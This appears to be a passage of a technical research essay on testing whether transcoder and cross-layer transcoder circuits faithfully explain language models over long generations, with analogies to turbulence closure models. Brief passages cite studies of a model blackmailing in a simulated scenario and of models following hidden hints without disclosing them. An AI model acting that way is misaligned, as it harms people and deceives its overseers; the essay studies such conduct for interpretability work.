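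This test does not measure how often each model reaches such a point on its own. Suppose the original reaches it in one answer out of 400, and the replacement in one out of 200. With the rates above, and if the behaviour never starts any other way, both models would show it in one answer per thousand, even though the replacement reaches the starting point twice as often and continues from it half as often. Researchers should therefore estimate the two rates separately, using ordinary rollouts to measure how often each model reaches the starting point and targeted starts to measure how often it continues.

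## Test whether a circuit still explains the model many tokens later

A circuit is a claim about how the original model generated its text. It needs separate tests because rollout statistics only compare the text two models generate.

Two systems can behave the same way while using different steps. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Both are always right, so comparing their answers will never show which method either one uses. Similarly, a replacement model could match the original's accuracy, length and typical mistakes while using different steps. The Smagorinsky closure is a milder case, since its simulations run stably even though the stress is badly wrong.

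Two models can also follow the same steps but behave differently. If researchers add small random errors to the original model's MLP outputs, its features and the connections between them stay the same, but its long calculations may still fail. Researchers therefore can't tell from a failed rollout alone whether the circuit was right.

### An absolute value computed the wrong way

A transcoder has limited room to compute things differently from the original model, because it has to reproduce the original's state after every layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, compares this to forcing two sorting programs to match each other's memory after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But the note gives an example in which a transcoder goes wrong within a single layer.

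The true model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons for each number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned almost exactly these two features per entry. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, until it made up 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which fires on $p$ and outputs $p$:

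$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The features for the first three entries shifted so they no longer fired on $p$. The true model processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something the model had not.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ with an extra feature, because this takes one active feature, while handling $p$ in the true way takes three, and both give the right output. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

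A small change to the input shows how the transcoder differs from the true model. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, if the first entry of $p$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the true model returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three entries. The extra feature's activity also falls from 1 to 0.9, so if the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three. A shortcut with no visible error on recorded data could therefore cause errors on the shifted inputs of a rollout.

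Olah got rid of the extra feature by also penalising the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would take too long, so the penalty compares their effect on random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

Some of the other features were still slightly off afterwards. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where several concepts share each neuron and part of the MLP's Jacobian is a by-product of that sharing. For the same reason, some of the mismatch behind the low Jacobian similarity that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured may be harmless. Olah asks readers to give the note no more weight than a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting.

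### Two steps rewritten as one

CLTs have more room to take a different route, because their features can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that a CLT can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. The evidence comes from a small model whose circuit the researchers built by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons and its second has one:

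$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1. Likewise, if the other pair differs, either $g$ or $h$ equals 1. The output $i$ is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but under enough pressure towards sparsity it never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data recovered the two steps.

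This happens because the CLT loss penalises each feature according to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose a feature with activity 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, whereas two separate features would have a total length of 2. Where the tanh function levels off, every active feature incurs about the same penalty, so one feature incurs about half the penalty of two. Once an early feature is active, using it to produce a later layer's output as well adds little to the loss.

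A shortcut of this kind is easy to write by hand:

$$\hat{\imath} = \sum_{s,t\,=\,\pm 1}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

It agrees with $i$ on all 16 inputs and on every other input with values between −1 and 1. The table shows two ways to tell them apart.

| Test | True model | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, with $e$ set to 0 between the layers | 0 | 1 |
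| $a=1,\ b=1,\ c=2,\ d=-1$ | 1 | 0 |

When the researchers discussed the work in public, one commenter asked for a test like the one in the last row, on inputs unlike the training data, and cared about unfaithful circuits only as far as they lead to wrong predictions on such inputs. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful, but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every input. The shortcut above partly supports both views. It fails on an unfamiliar input, but a tester who tried only values between −1 and 1 would miss this, while setting $e$ to zero reveals the problem immediately.

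Another commenter pointed out that a single layer can solve this task and wondered whether it mattered that the CLT had found such a solution. The reply was that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task. That seems right for anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing an intermediate step.

The evidence from real models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the two methods' explanations of how the model predicts "sell" as the next word in a list of verbs from a well-known software licence. In the CLT's graph, the model appeared to look up the answer from the licence's own words. The per-layer graph also included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired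 on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers concede that the CLT's version could be the accurate one.

The researchers prefer to fix this by penalising each decoder vector separately. A commenter who tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

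Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which their CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT's graph is shorter and easier to read, but it leaves out the way Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in the per-layer version.

### What one attribution graph covers

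An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt, even if the transcoder is perfectly faithful. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Their default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and still accounts for roughly 80 percent of the behaviour. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification. With that approach, fully explaining a 1,000-token answer would require 1,000 graphs.

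Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model attended where it did. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "B" in the question, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this to the graphs.

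### What a claim about a long answer adds

Suppose a graph shows which features produce the subtotal 36 at token 40 of a calculation, and researchers claim that this circuit also explains the total at token 400. The graph is no evidence for three things their claim requires: that the same or similar features produce the other subtotals, that the circuit keeps affecting later tokens through the "36" the model wrote, and that attention at token 400 retrieves that number from among all the others in the text.

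*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a circuit that relies heavily on attention. When the larger Qwen3 models complete a rhyming couplet, features for "near the end of a line" become active partway through the second line. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending, and attention brings the rhyme sound forward from there. The researchers needed separate interventions to show that the line-ending features guide attention.

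### Rebuild the graph along the original's answer

Researchers can test whether a circuit recurs by letting the original model write an answer, then building a new graph at each of several positions in that answer. Zhao and colleagues already build a graph for each step of written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into one compact graph per sentence.

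We recommend choosing the positions by a fixed rule before looking at any graphs. For example, researchers could draw 30 positions at random from places where the circuit should be active and 30 from places where it should not. If the circuit appears at all 30 of the expected places, they can be 95 percent confident that it is present at 90 percent or more of such places. They should also record the share of influence that comes from error nodes at each position. If that share grows over the course of the answer, the graphs explain less of what the model is doing at later positions.

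Requiring exactly the same features each time would be too strict. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts they tried that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Features also became more specialised as the CLT grew. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* instead counts a feature as planning for a word if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the word or has the word in five of the ten texts that activate it most. Setting such a rule in advance prevents researchers from changing the labels to fit the features they find.

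Each of these graphs includes stored errors, so this test shows only whether the proposed circuit keeps appearing, not whether errors build up.

### Change a feature and let both models write

Intervening on the circuit is a stronger test. Researchers suppress or boost its features at one position in the original model and in the replacement, let each model finish its response, and compare the effects. Suppose suppressing the subtotal features lowers the original's success rate from 80 to 30 percent and the replacement's from 60 to 15. The drops of 50 and 45 points are close, even though the replacement is worse at the task. If the replacement fell only from 60 to 55, it would be getting its answers in some other way.

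Comparing two drops takes four times as many generations as comparing two rates with the same precision. It needs four sets of generations instead of two, and each set has to be twice as large.

No published study appears to have made this comparison with a complete replacement model generating text freely. Several have done part of it by changing transcoder features in the original model and letting it generate text. Their results show why it is important to examine the whole text.

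Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Features for the planned word were active on the newline before the line, and injecting a different word's feature made the model end the line with that word in 70 percent of 25 poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used openly available CLTs to test whether this holds in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

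In the main rollout test, the prompt ended at a newline. Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme there, injected another word's feature, and let the model write the whole line. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, so a check of only the next token would have counted the intervention as a success. But the number of lines ending in the new rhyme group rose only from 21 to 38. Excluding lines that ended on the injected word itself, the count went from 17 to 23, a difference that chance easily explains.

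Jacopin also tried a stricter count that excludes every line containing the injected word. Steering reduced this count from 20 to zero, which Jacopin takes to mean that it removed rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That conclusion is too strong, because at most 17 of the steered lines lacked the injected word, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of those would have ended in the new rhyme group.

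The CLT's features might have missed a real plan, so Jacopin ran another test without a transcoder. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme, and copied the entire residual stream at the newline from one poem into the other, at every layer. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 percent, so the state at the newline hardly affects the rhyme in this model. The result doesn't show when the model selects a rhyme, because it could still retrieve the receiving poem's own rhyme word through attention, as the larger Qwen3 models do.

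The study also shows the value of reporting actual probabilities. In the smallest model, an intervention made the injected word 33,860 times more likely, but its probability was only 0.9 percent. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, so the position of the effect is weak evidence about the circuit. In the two models where the injected word became likely enough to change the text, its probability reached 48 and 85 percent, while no random feature raised the word it most promotes above 0.3 percent.

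*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found longer-lasting effects in larger models. At the end of a couplet's first line, the study suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Their success rate on ordinary couplets was about 60 percent.

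They then removed the last word of each second line and had the models complete it again. With steering on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the line had been written with or without steering. With steering off, they completed lines written under steering with the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The written words therefore contributed little to the new rhyme, and the effect probably travelled through the altered internal state at the end of the first line. A test of any long-range circuit should include this step to separate effects carried by the written text from those stored in the cached keys and values.

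### Resample from the middle of an answer

Resampling shows which sentences change the outcome, without requiring a circuit to start from. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that analysing a single forward pass is too fine-grained for models that read their own output. They used 20 answers to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They cut each answer before every sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence included. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

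$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning in its place.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most effect. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and forced it to answer, calculations appeared to matter most. A calculation often follows from the plan, so the model usually does it anyway if it can keep writing. So a circuit can describe a calculation accurately and still explain little about why the model reached one answer and not another.

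A model may also bring a deleted idea back later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many interventions it took to keep an idea out of the text. The paper also compared sentences inserted to discourage a model from blackmail in a simulated scenario. Sentences written by hand or by other models changed the outcome very little, while sentences the model itself had sampled at that point had much larger effects. Text inserted to test a circuit should therefore be something the model could plausibly have written there.

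In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of each response into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations choosing the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence. If the hint's effect builds up this way, a graph of any single token would capture only a small part of it. But some of the rise would occur with any reasoning that leads to that answer, hinted or not. Comparing these responses with unhinted ones that reached the same answer would show how much of the rise comes from the hint.

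Other methods measure links between parts of an answer more directly. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in later sentences changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Resampling includes indirect effects, so the two shouldn't match exactly. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that the attention test measures changes in the predictions at a sentence's position, not the effect on the particular sentence the model wrote. Its own method, AttriCoT, fits a causal model to the results of many such interventions. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that older attribution tools become very slow on long reasoning and tend to credit the model's intermediate text instead of the original prompt. Crediting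 the intermediate text is a flaw when the goal is to find which part of the prompt mattered, but less of one when testing whether an effect travels through the written text.

None of these methods identifies transcoder features. Researchers could connect them to a circuit by finding a sentence with a large effect, building graphs at the tokens where the model committed to it, and suppressing the circuit there before resampling. In principle they could also estimate a feature's effect over every text the model might write. If $z$ scales the feature's activity and $F$ scores the finished text, then

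$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}\Big[F(x)\sum_t \frac{d}{dz}\log P_z(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

The feature gets credit for making the sampled tokens more likely in texts that score well. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, but nobody seems to have tried it on a transcoder circuit. The estimates would also get noisier as texts get longer.

To test a replacement model, we recommend letting both models continue from the same points in the original model's answer and comparing the importance of each sentence. If a planning sentence changes the original's final answers but hardly affects the replacement's, the two models use the text differently, even if they are equally accurate. Very small importance values mean little, because even two sets of 100 continuations from the same model at the same point would differ by about 0.01 nats on average when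 there are two possible answers.

### Replace the features with their descriptions

The strictest test replaces the features' own computation with written descriptions of what they detect. If researchers say that a feature detects subtotals, that description should be enough to predict when it fires. Paulo and Belrose tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on any token, and had a language model write a short explanation of each feature. Llama 3 Instruct 8B then read each explanation and the surrounding text and predicted how active the feature should be. These predictions replaced the activations computed by the transcoder's encoder.

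When every feature was predicted this way, the loss was about the same as with the MLP's output deleted. It matched the loss of a Pythia model trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data, compared with 25 percent for the transcoder alone. Even this result required a correction that forced each feature's predicted activity to follow a realistic distribution. Without it, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

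False alarms caused most of the trouble. Even if the predictor were right about inactive features 99 percent of the time, it would switch on about 330 features per token by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. It was right only about 80 percent of the time, so it made about 6,500 such mistakes per token. The correction removed many of these but also switched off features that should have been active.

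The result came from short automatic explanations and a fairly small predictor, and better versions of both might do much better. In one variant, Paulo and Belrose took the realistic distribution from the features' true activity on the test prompts, and the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP deleted. All of these tests used given text, so the model never had to continue from its own output as it would in a rollout.

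Rewriting a whole layer for a 1,000-token rollout would take about 33 million predictions. A more practical test would replace only the features in the proposed circuit and leave the rest of the transcoder running. The rollouts should then be clearly better than rollouts with those features switched off. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that this standard is hard to meet. When they replaced randomly chosen features, the model did worse than when they set part of the transcoder to zero.

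## Train on the replacement's own states, and check what that does to the explanation

Turbulence researchers have two main ways to repair a closure that fails on its own output. They can train it inside a running simulation, or design it so that it cannot add energy to the simulation. Both repairs have counterparts for replacement models, and both can change what the replacement explains.

### Training a closure through the solver

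To train a closure inside a simulation, researchers start the coarse simulation from a recorded state, run it for several steps and compare the result with the recorded flow. Agdestein and Sanderse (2024), in *Discretize first, filter next*, use both the ordinary loss and this one:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{\|m_\theta(\bar{u})-C\|^2}{\|C\|^2}, \qquad L_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|\bar{v}_i-\bar{u}_i\|^2}{\|\bar{u}_i\|^2}$$

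As before, $\bar{u}$ is the filtered true flow, $C$ is the true missing term and $\bar{v}$ is the coarse simulation's own flow. With $L_{\text{post}}$, the closure receives $\bar{v}$, so it trains on states that its own errors have altered.

The training program also has to work out how a change in the network's parameters $\theta$ affects the flow many steps later. If $S$ is one step of the solver,

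$$\bar{v}_{n+1} = S\big(\bar{v}_n,\,m_\theta(\bar{v}_n)\big), \qquad \frac{d\bar{v}_{n+1}}{d\theta} = A_n\frac{d\bar{v}_n}{d\theta} + B_n\frac{\partial m_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $A_n$ is the sensitivity of the next state to the current state, and $B_n$ is the sensitivity of the next state to the closure's output. The term with $A_n$ carries earlier changes forward, and in a chaotic flow it grows. If each step enlarged a difference by 10 percent, 50 steps would multiply it by 117 and 120 steps by more than 90,000. Agdestein and Sanderse used 50 steps. They cite work on a simpler chaotic equation in which 30 steps gave the best long-term results and 120 did poorly.

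*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) tested a version that drops the term with $A_n$. The network still trains on states altered by its own errors, but the gradients leave out how its earlier outputs affected those states. This version was nearly as accurate as the full method, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on the altered states. That is encouraging for language models because sampling a token interrupts the chain of derivatives anyway.

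MacArt, Sirignano and Freund (2021), in *Embedded training of neural-network sub-grid-scale turbulence models*, trained the same network both ways on a simulated jet. The version trained to match the stress matched it well on recorded data, but got even the average velocity wrong in simulation. The version trained through the solver, over stretches of only five coarse time steps, reproduced the average velocity almost perfectly. A Smagorinsky closure that adjusts its constant during the run needed twice as many grid points in each direction to reach similar accuracy.

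Agdestein and Sanderse had more varied results because they changed the solver as well as the training. Their fluid cannot be compressed, so the flow into each grid cell must equal the flow out. One version of their coarse simulation enforced this balance after adding the closure's output. The other enforced it before, so the closure could upset it. To make training data, they averaged the detailed velocities either over the faces of each coarse cell, which preserves the balance, or over its volume, which does not.

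| Coarse simulation | Averaging | After a priori training | After further training through the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance enforced last | Faces | Accurate | Slightly better |
| Balance enforced last | Volume | Clearly less accurate | As good as with faces |
| Closure can upset the balance | Either | Unstable, usually worse than no closure | Smaller error, but still unstable |

In the unstable case, training through the solver only delayed the failure. The solver conserves energy only while the balance holds, and the network did not learn to maintain that balance. Changing where the closure entered the equations solved the problem.

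Ordinary a priori training was nearly enough when the balance was enforced and the averaging was done over faces. Agdestein (2026), in *Data-driven discrete closure models for large-eddy simulation of incompressible turbulence*, also reports that training through the solver became increasingly computationally demanding for large three-dimensional flows. It therefore makes sense to improve the training data first, as Wu and Lele did by varying the filters, and to train through the solver only if that fails.

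### Closures that cannot add energy

The second repair limits what a closure can do, whatever it has learned. In *Energy-Conserving Neural Network Closure Model for Long-Time Accurate and Stable 2D LES*, van Gastelen, Edeling and Sanderse (2025) build the closure's output from two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, which depend on the current flow through a neural network:

$$m_\theta(\bar{v}) = (K-K^{\top})\,\bar{v} - Q^{\top}Q\,\bar{v}$$

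Multiplying by $\bar{v}^{\top}$ gives the rate at which the closure changes the flow's energy:

$$\bar{v}^{\top}m_\theta(\bar{v}) = \bar{v}^{\top}K\bar{v} - \bar{v}^{\top}K^{\top}\bar{v} - \|Q\bar{v}\|^2 = -\|Q\bar{v}\|^2 \le 0$$

The two terms with $K$ are equal, so they cancel. This skew-symmetric part of the closure can move energy around but cannot create it. The part with $Q$ can only remove energy. The closure therefore can't make the simulation blow up, except through time-stepping errors.

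Van Gastelen and colleagues trained this skew-symmetric closure and two unconstrained designs through the solver, five times each. Simulations were unstable with two of the five networks of one unconstrained design, three of the five of the other, and none of the skew-symmetric closures. For the unconstrained designs, then, whether a simulation stayed stable could depend on the random start of training. Researchers who retrain a replacement model should also test several training runs before they credit the method.

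The skew-symmetric closure never returns energy to the large motions, and it drained too much energy from them. On the coarsest grid, where the true missing term mostly returned energy, no closure did well. But the constraint helped in a long test, where closures trained on stretches of 5 time units were run in a forced flow for 500. The unconstrained networks failed early. Of the closures that completed the test, the skew-symmetric one had the most accurate energy spectrum except in the smallest motions.

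Researchers could limit how much a transcoder enlarges a disturbance in its input, even though language models have no energy to conserve. This would probably have a similar drawback. The original MLP may need to enlarge a small difference, such as the one that separates two digits, and a transcoder with a strict limit would blur it.

Another option is to constrain how the replacement computes its outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the original model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. It trains them so that the model still works without the pieces a prediction doesn't need, even when an adversary chooses which of those to remove. This leaves less room for a replacement to reach the same outputs through a different computation. The method has so far decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and it does not guarantee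 good long generations.

### What a transcoder can train on

Ordinary transcoder training uses the original model's activations on given text, so it doesn't prepare the transcoder for altered activations or altered text. Other training methods cover one or both.

| Training | Activations | Text | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | Original model's | Given | None |
| Sequential reconstruction | Replacement's | Given | Between layers |
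| Next-token loss, all layers replaced | Replacement's | Given or written by the original | Between layers |
| On-policy distillation | Replacement's | Written by the replacement | Between layers and through the text |

In sequential reconstruction, a transcoder receives an altered input $\hat{h}'$ where the original MLP would have received $h'$. Researchers then have to choose a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = \|\mathrm{TC}(\hat{h}')-\mathrm{MLP}(\hat{h}')\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}} = \|\mathrm{TC}(\hat{h}')-\mathrm{MLP}(h')\|^2$$

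$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ trains the transcoder to match the MLP's output on the altered input, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}}$ trains it to match the MLP's output on the original input, which means undoing earlier errors.

Suppose the original model multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3, and the first substitute can only multiply by 1.5. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}}$, the second substitute learns to multiply by 4, and the final result is correct. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$, it learns to multiply by 3, as the original's second step does, and the final result is 4.5 times the input instead of 6 times. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}}$ therefore gives the more accurate result, but its second substitute hasn't learned what the original's second step does.

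Freitas and colleagues describe the problem in a running simulation as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right output for each input stays the same. They compare it to language models drifting when fed their own output. This description fits $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ for transcoders exactly, because the MLP gives the right output for any input. Turbulence researchers usually lack such a target, since many detailed flows fit the same coarse flow. We recommend trying $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ before the output losses below. We also recommend treating the altered inputs as fixed during each update, so that training doesn't push earlier transcoders to produce inputs on which later ones can easily match the MLP.

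### Off-policy and on-policy losses

A next-token loss compares the two models' predictions instead of the outputs of single layers. O'Neill and Reid wrote two such losses for their compressed cache. With $P$ for the original model and $Q_\theta$ for the altered one, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t(x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathrm{sg}(Q_\theta)}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t(x)\Big]$$

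$$D_t(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The losses differ only in which model generates the text. For texts of a fixed length, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}$ is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ from the chain rule, divided by the length. Training on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}$ can correct errors that pass between layers, but it gives little weight to prefixes that $P$ rarely generates. In the earlier example with repeated tokens, training on $Q$'s text would give the faulty predictions after repeats about 450 times as much weight.

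The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the training treats the sampled text as fixed. Without it, the gradient would have a second part:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\frac{\partial D_t}{\partial\theta}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t D_t\Big)\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log Q_\theta(x)\Big]$$

The second part makes texts more likely when the two models mostly agree on them. A replacement model could therefore learn to write repetitive text, on which agreement is easy. Leaving out the second part removes that incentive.

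Several recent studies trained dictionaries or transcoders on a next-token loss. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) combined KL divergence with the squared error for only the last 25 million training tokens, a few percent of a typical total. This cut the SAEs' added prediction loss by 20 to 50 percent, but some scores on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE features, rose while others fell. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same kind of fine-tuning can also improve transcoders' performance inside the model.

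Neither study trained on text written by the altered model. O'Neill and Reid did, and at moderate compression they recovered most of the accuracy lost on long answers, but their codec has no readable features. How on-policy training affects readable features is therefore still unknown.

### When one error hides another

The main objection to training on outputs is that it rewards anything that restores the output, including an error in one substitute that cancels an error in another. In the multiplication example, a researcher who read the trained second step as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original multiplies by 4.

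MacArt and colleagues found signs of such compensation in their trained neural-network closure. They took a simple formula, the sum of a Smagorinsky term and the nonlinear gradient closure, and fitted it both to the network's output and to the true stress. In the fit to the network, the Smagorinsky term was about 14 times as strong as in the fit to the true stress, and the gradient term was a third as strong. In simulation, the formula gave a reasonable average velocity with the coefficients fitted to the network, but not with those fitted to the true stress.

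The network's output also lacked the symmetry of the true stress ($\tau_{12}=\tau_{21}$). When MacArt and colleagues forced the output to be symmetric, the simulations usually became markedly worse. They argue that the solver's equations on a coarse grid do not have this symmetry. The network had probably learned a mixture of the stress and a correction for the solver, which helps with forecasting but makes its output a poor estimate of the stress.

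Agdestein and Sanderse found that their networks trained only a priori always matched the true missing term better than those trained further through the solver. This is weaker evidence of compensation, because training a network with limited capacity may also reduce its accuracy where errors do little harm. That may have happened with the corrected neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, which reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders but predicted tokens better.

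To distinguish the two, researchers can put some of the original layers back. In the multiplication example, the original first step followed by the trained second step multiplies by 8, which exposes the error. Hu and colleagues made this test part of their training with what they call a bridging loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_{\ell}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,R_{\le\ell}\,O_{>\ell}\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,O_{\le\ell}\,R_{>\ell}\big)\Big]$$

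Here $R_{\le\ell}\,O_{>\ell}$ is a hybrid that uses the replacement's layers up to $\ell$ and the original's after it, and $O_{\le\ell}\,R_{>\ell}$ is the reverse. In the first hybrid, later adapters can't correct the errors of earlier ones. In the second, a later adapter gets a clean input, so any correction it has learned for earlier errors makes its output worse. A 28-layer model has about 268 million possible combinations of original and replaced layers, and the bridging loss covers only those with a single switch.

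Hu and colleagues also trained adapters without the bridging loss. The internal states stayed close to the original model's, but the divergence rose substantially when the researchers replaced only some of the layers. Accurate internal states in the full replacement therefore didn't mean that each part worked by itself. Transcoders trained on outputs can also depend on their training conditions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that its weight pieces were more robust than end-to-end trained methods when the test protocol differed from the training protocol.

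Swapping layers cannot expose a shortcut within a single transcoder, such as the memorised input in Olah's example, if the shortcut gives the right output, so finding one takes an intervention. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 adapter features, 2.4 percent of the total. Removing these features shortened the adapted model's answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four test sets. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. The adapters had therefore identified features that matter in the original model, even though they were trained on outputs.

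### Testing what the training left out

Freitas and colleagues set an example for checking a trained replacement by examining quantities that their loss did not cover. Their closure used the three sizes of motion just above the simulation's cutoff to supply the two just below it. They trained it through 100 solver steps to reproduce only the sizes that the simulation keeps. It reproduced those sizes well but made their links to the supplied sizes too weak.

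In the full shell model, the ratios between neighbouring sizes of motion have the same distribution across a wide range of scales. With the closure, the distribution changed near the cutoff. Where the ratios involved the network's own output, even the average was wrong.

Compensation might not be the cause. Neither adding the supplied sizes to the loss nor using a larger network helped. Freitas and colleagues suspect that the closure needs memory of earlier states, because the current large motions do not determine the small ones. That explanation would not apply to a transcoder, whose input fully determines the MLP's output. Their result still shows that training through the solver can match every targeted statistic while the supplied part is still wrong.

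We recommend saving a copy of the replacement model's transcoders before any training on outputs, then comparing it with the trained version on measures outside the loss. These could include the divergence when one transcoder at a time runs inside the original model, how often pairs of features fire together, and how closely the replacement and original models agree on the effect of suppressing a feature. If rollouts improve and these measures hold steady, the transcoders have probably become more accurate on the states they encounter. If the measures get worse, some of the improvement probably comes from transcoders compensating for each other's errors.

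A measure loses much of its value as a check once it is part of the training loss. Hu and colleagues' tests with the first or last $k$ layers replaced use the same hybrids as their bridging loss, so good scores on those tests are partly a result of training on them. Their test with one middle layer replaced is more independent, because its hybrid switches between the original and replacement models twice, while those in the loss switch only once.

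### Choosing by purpose

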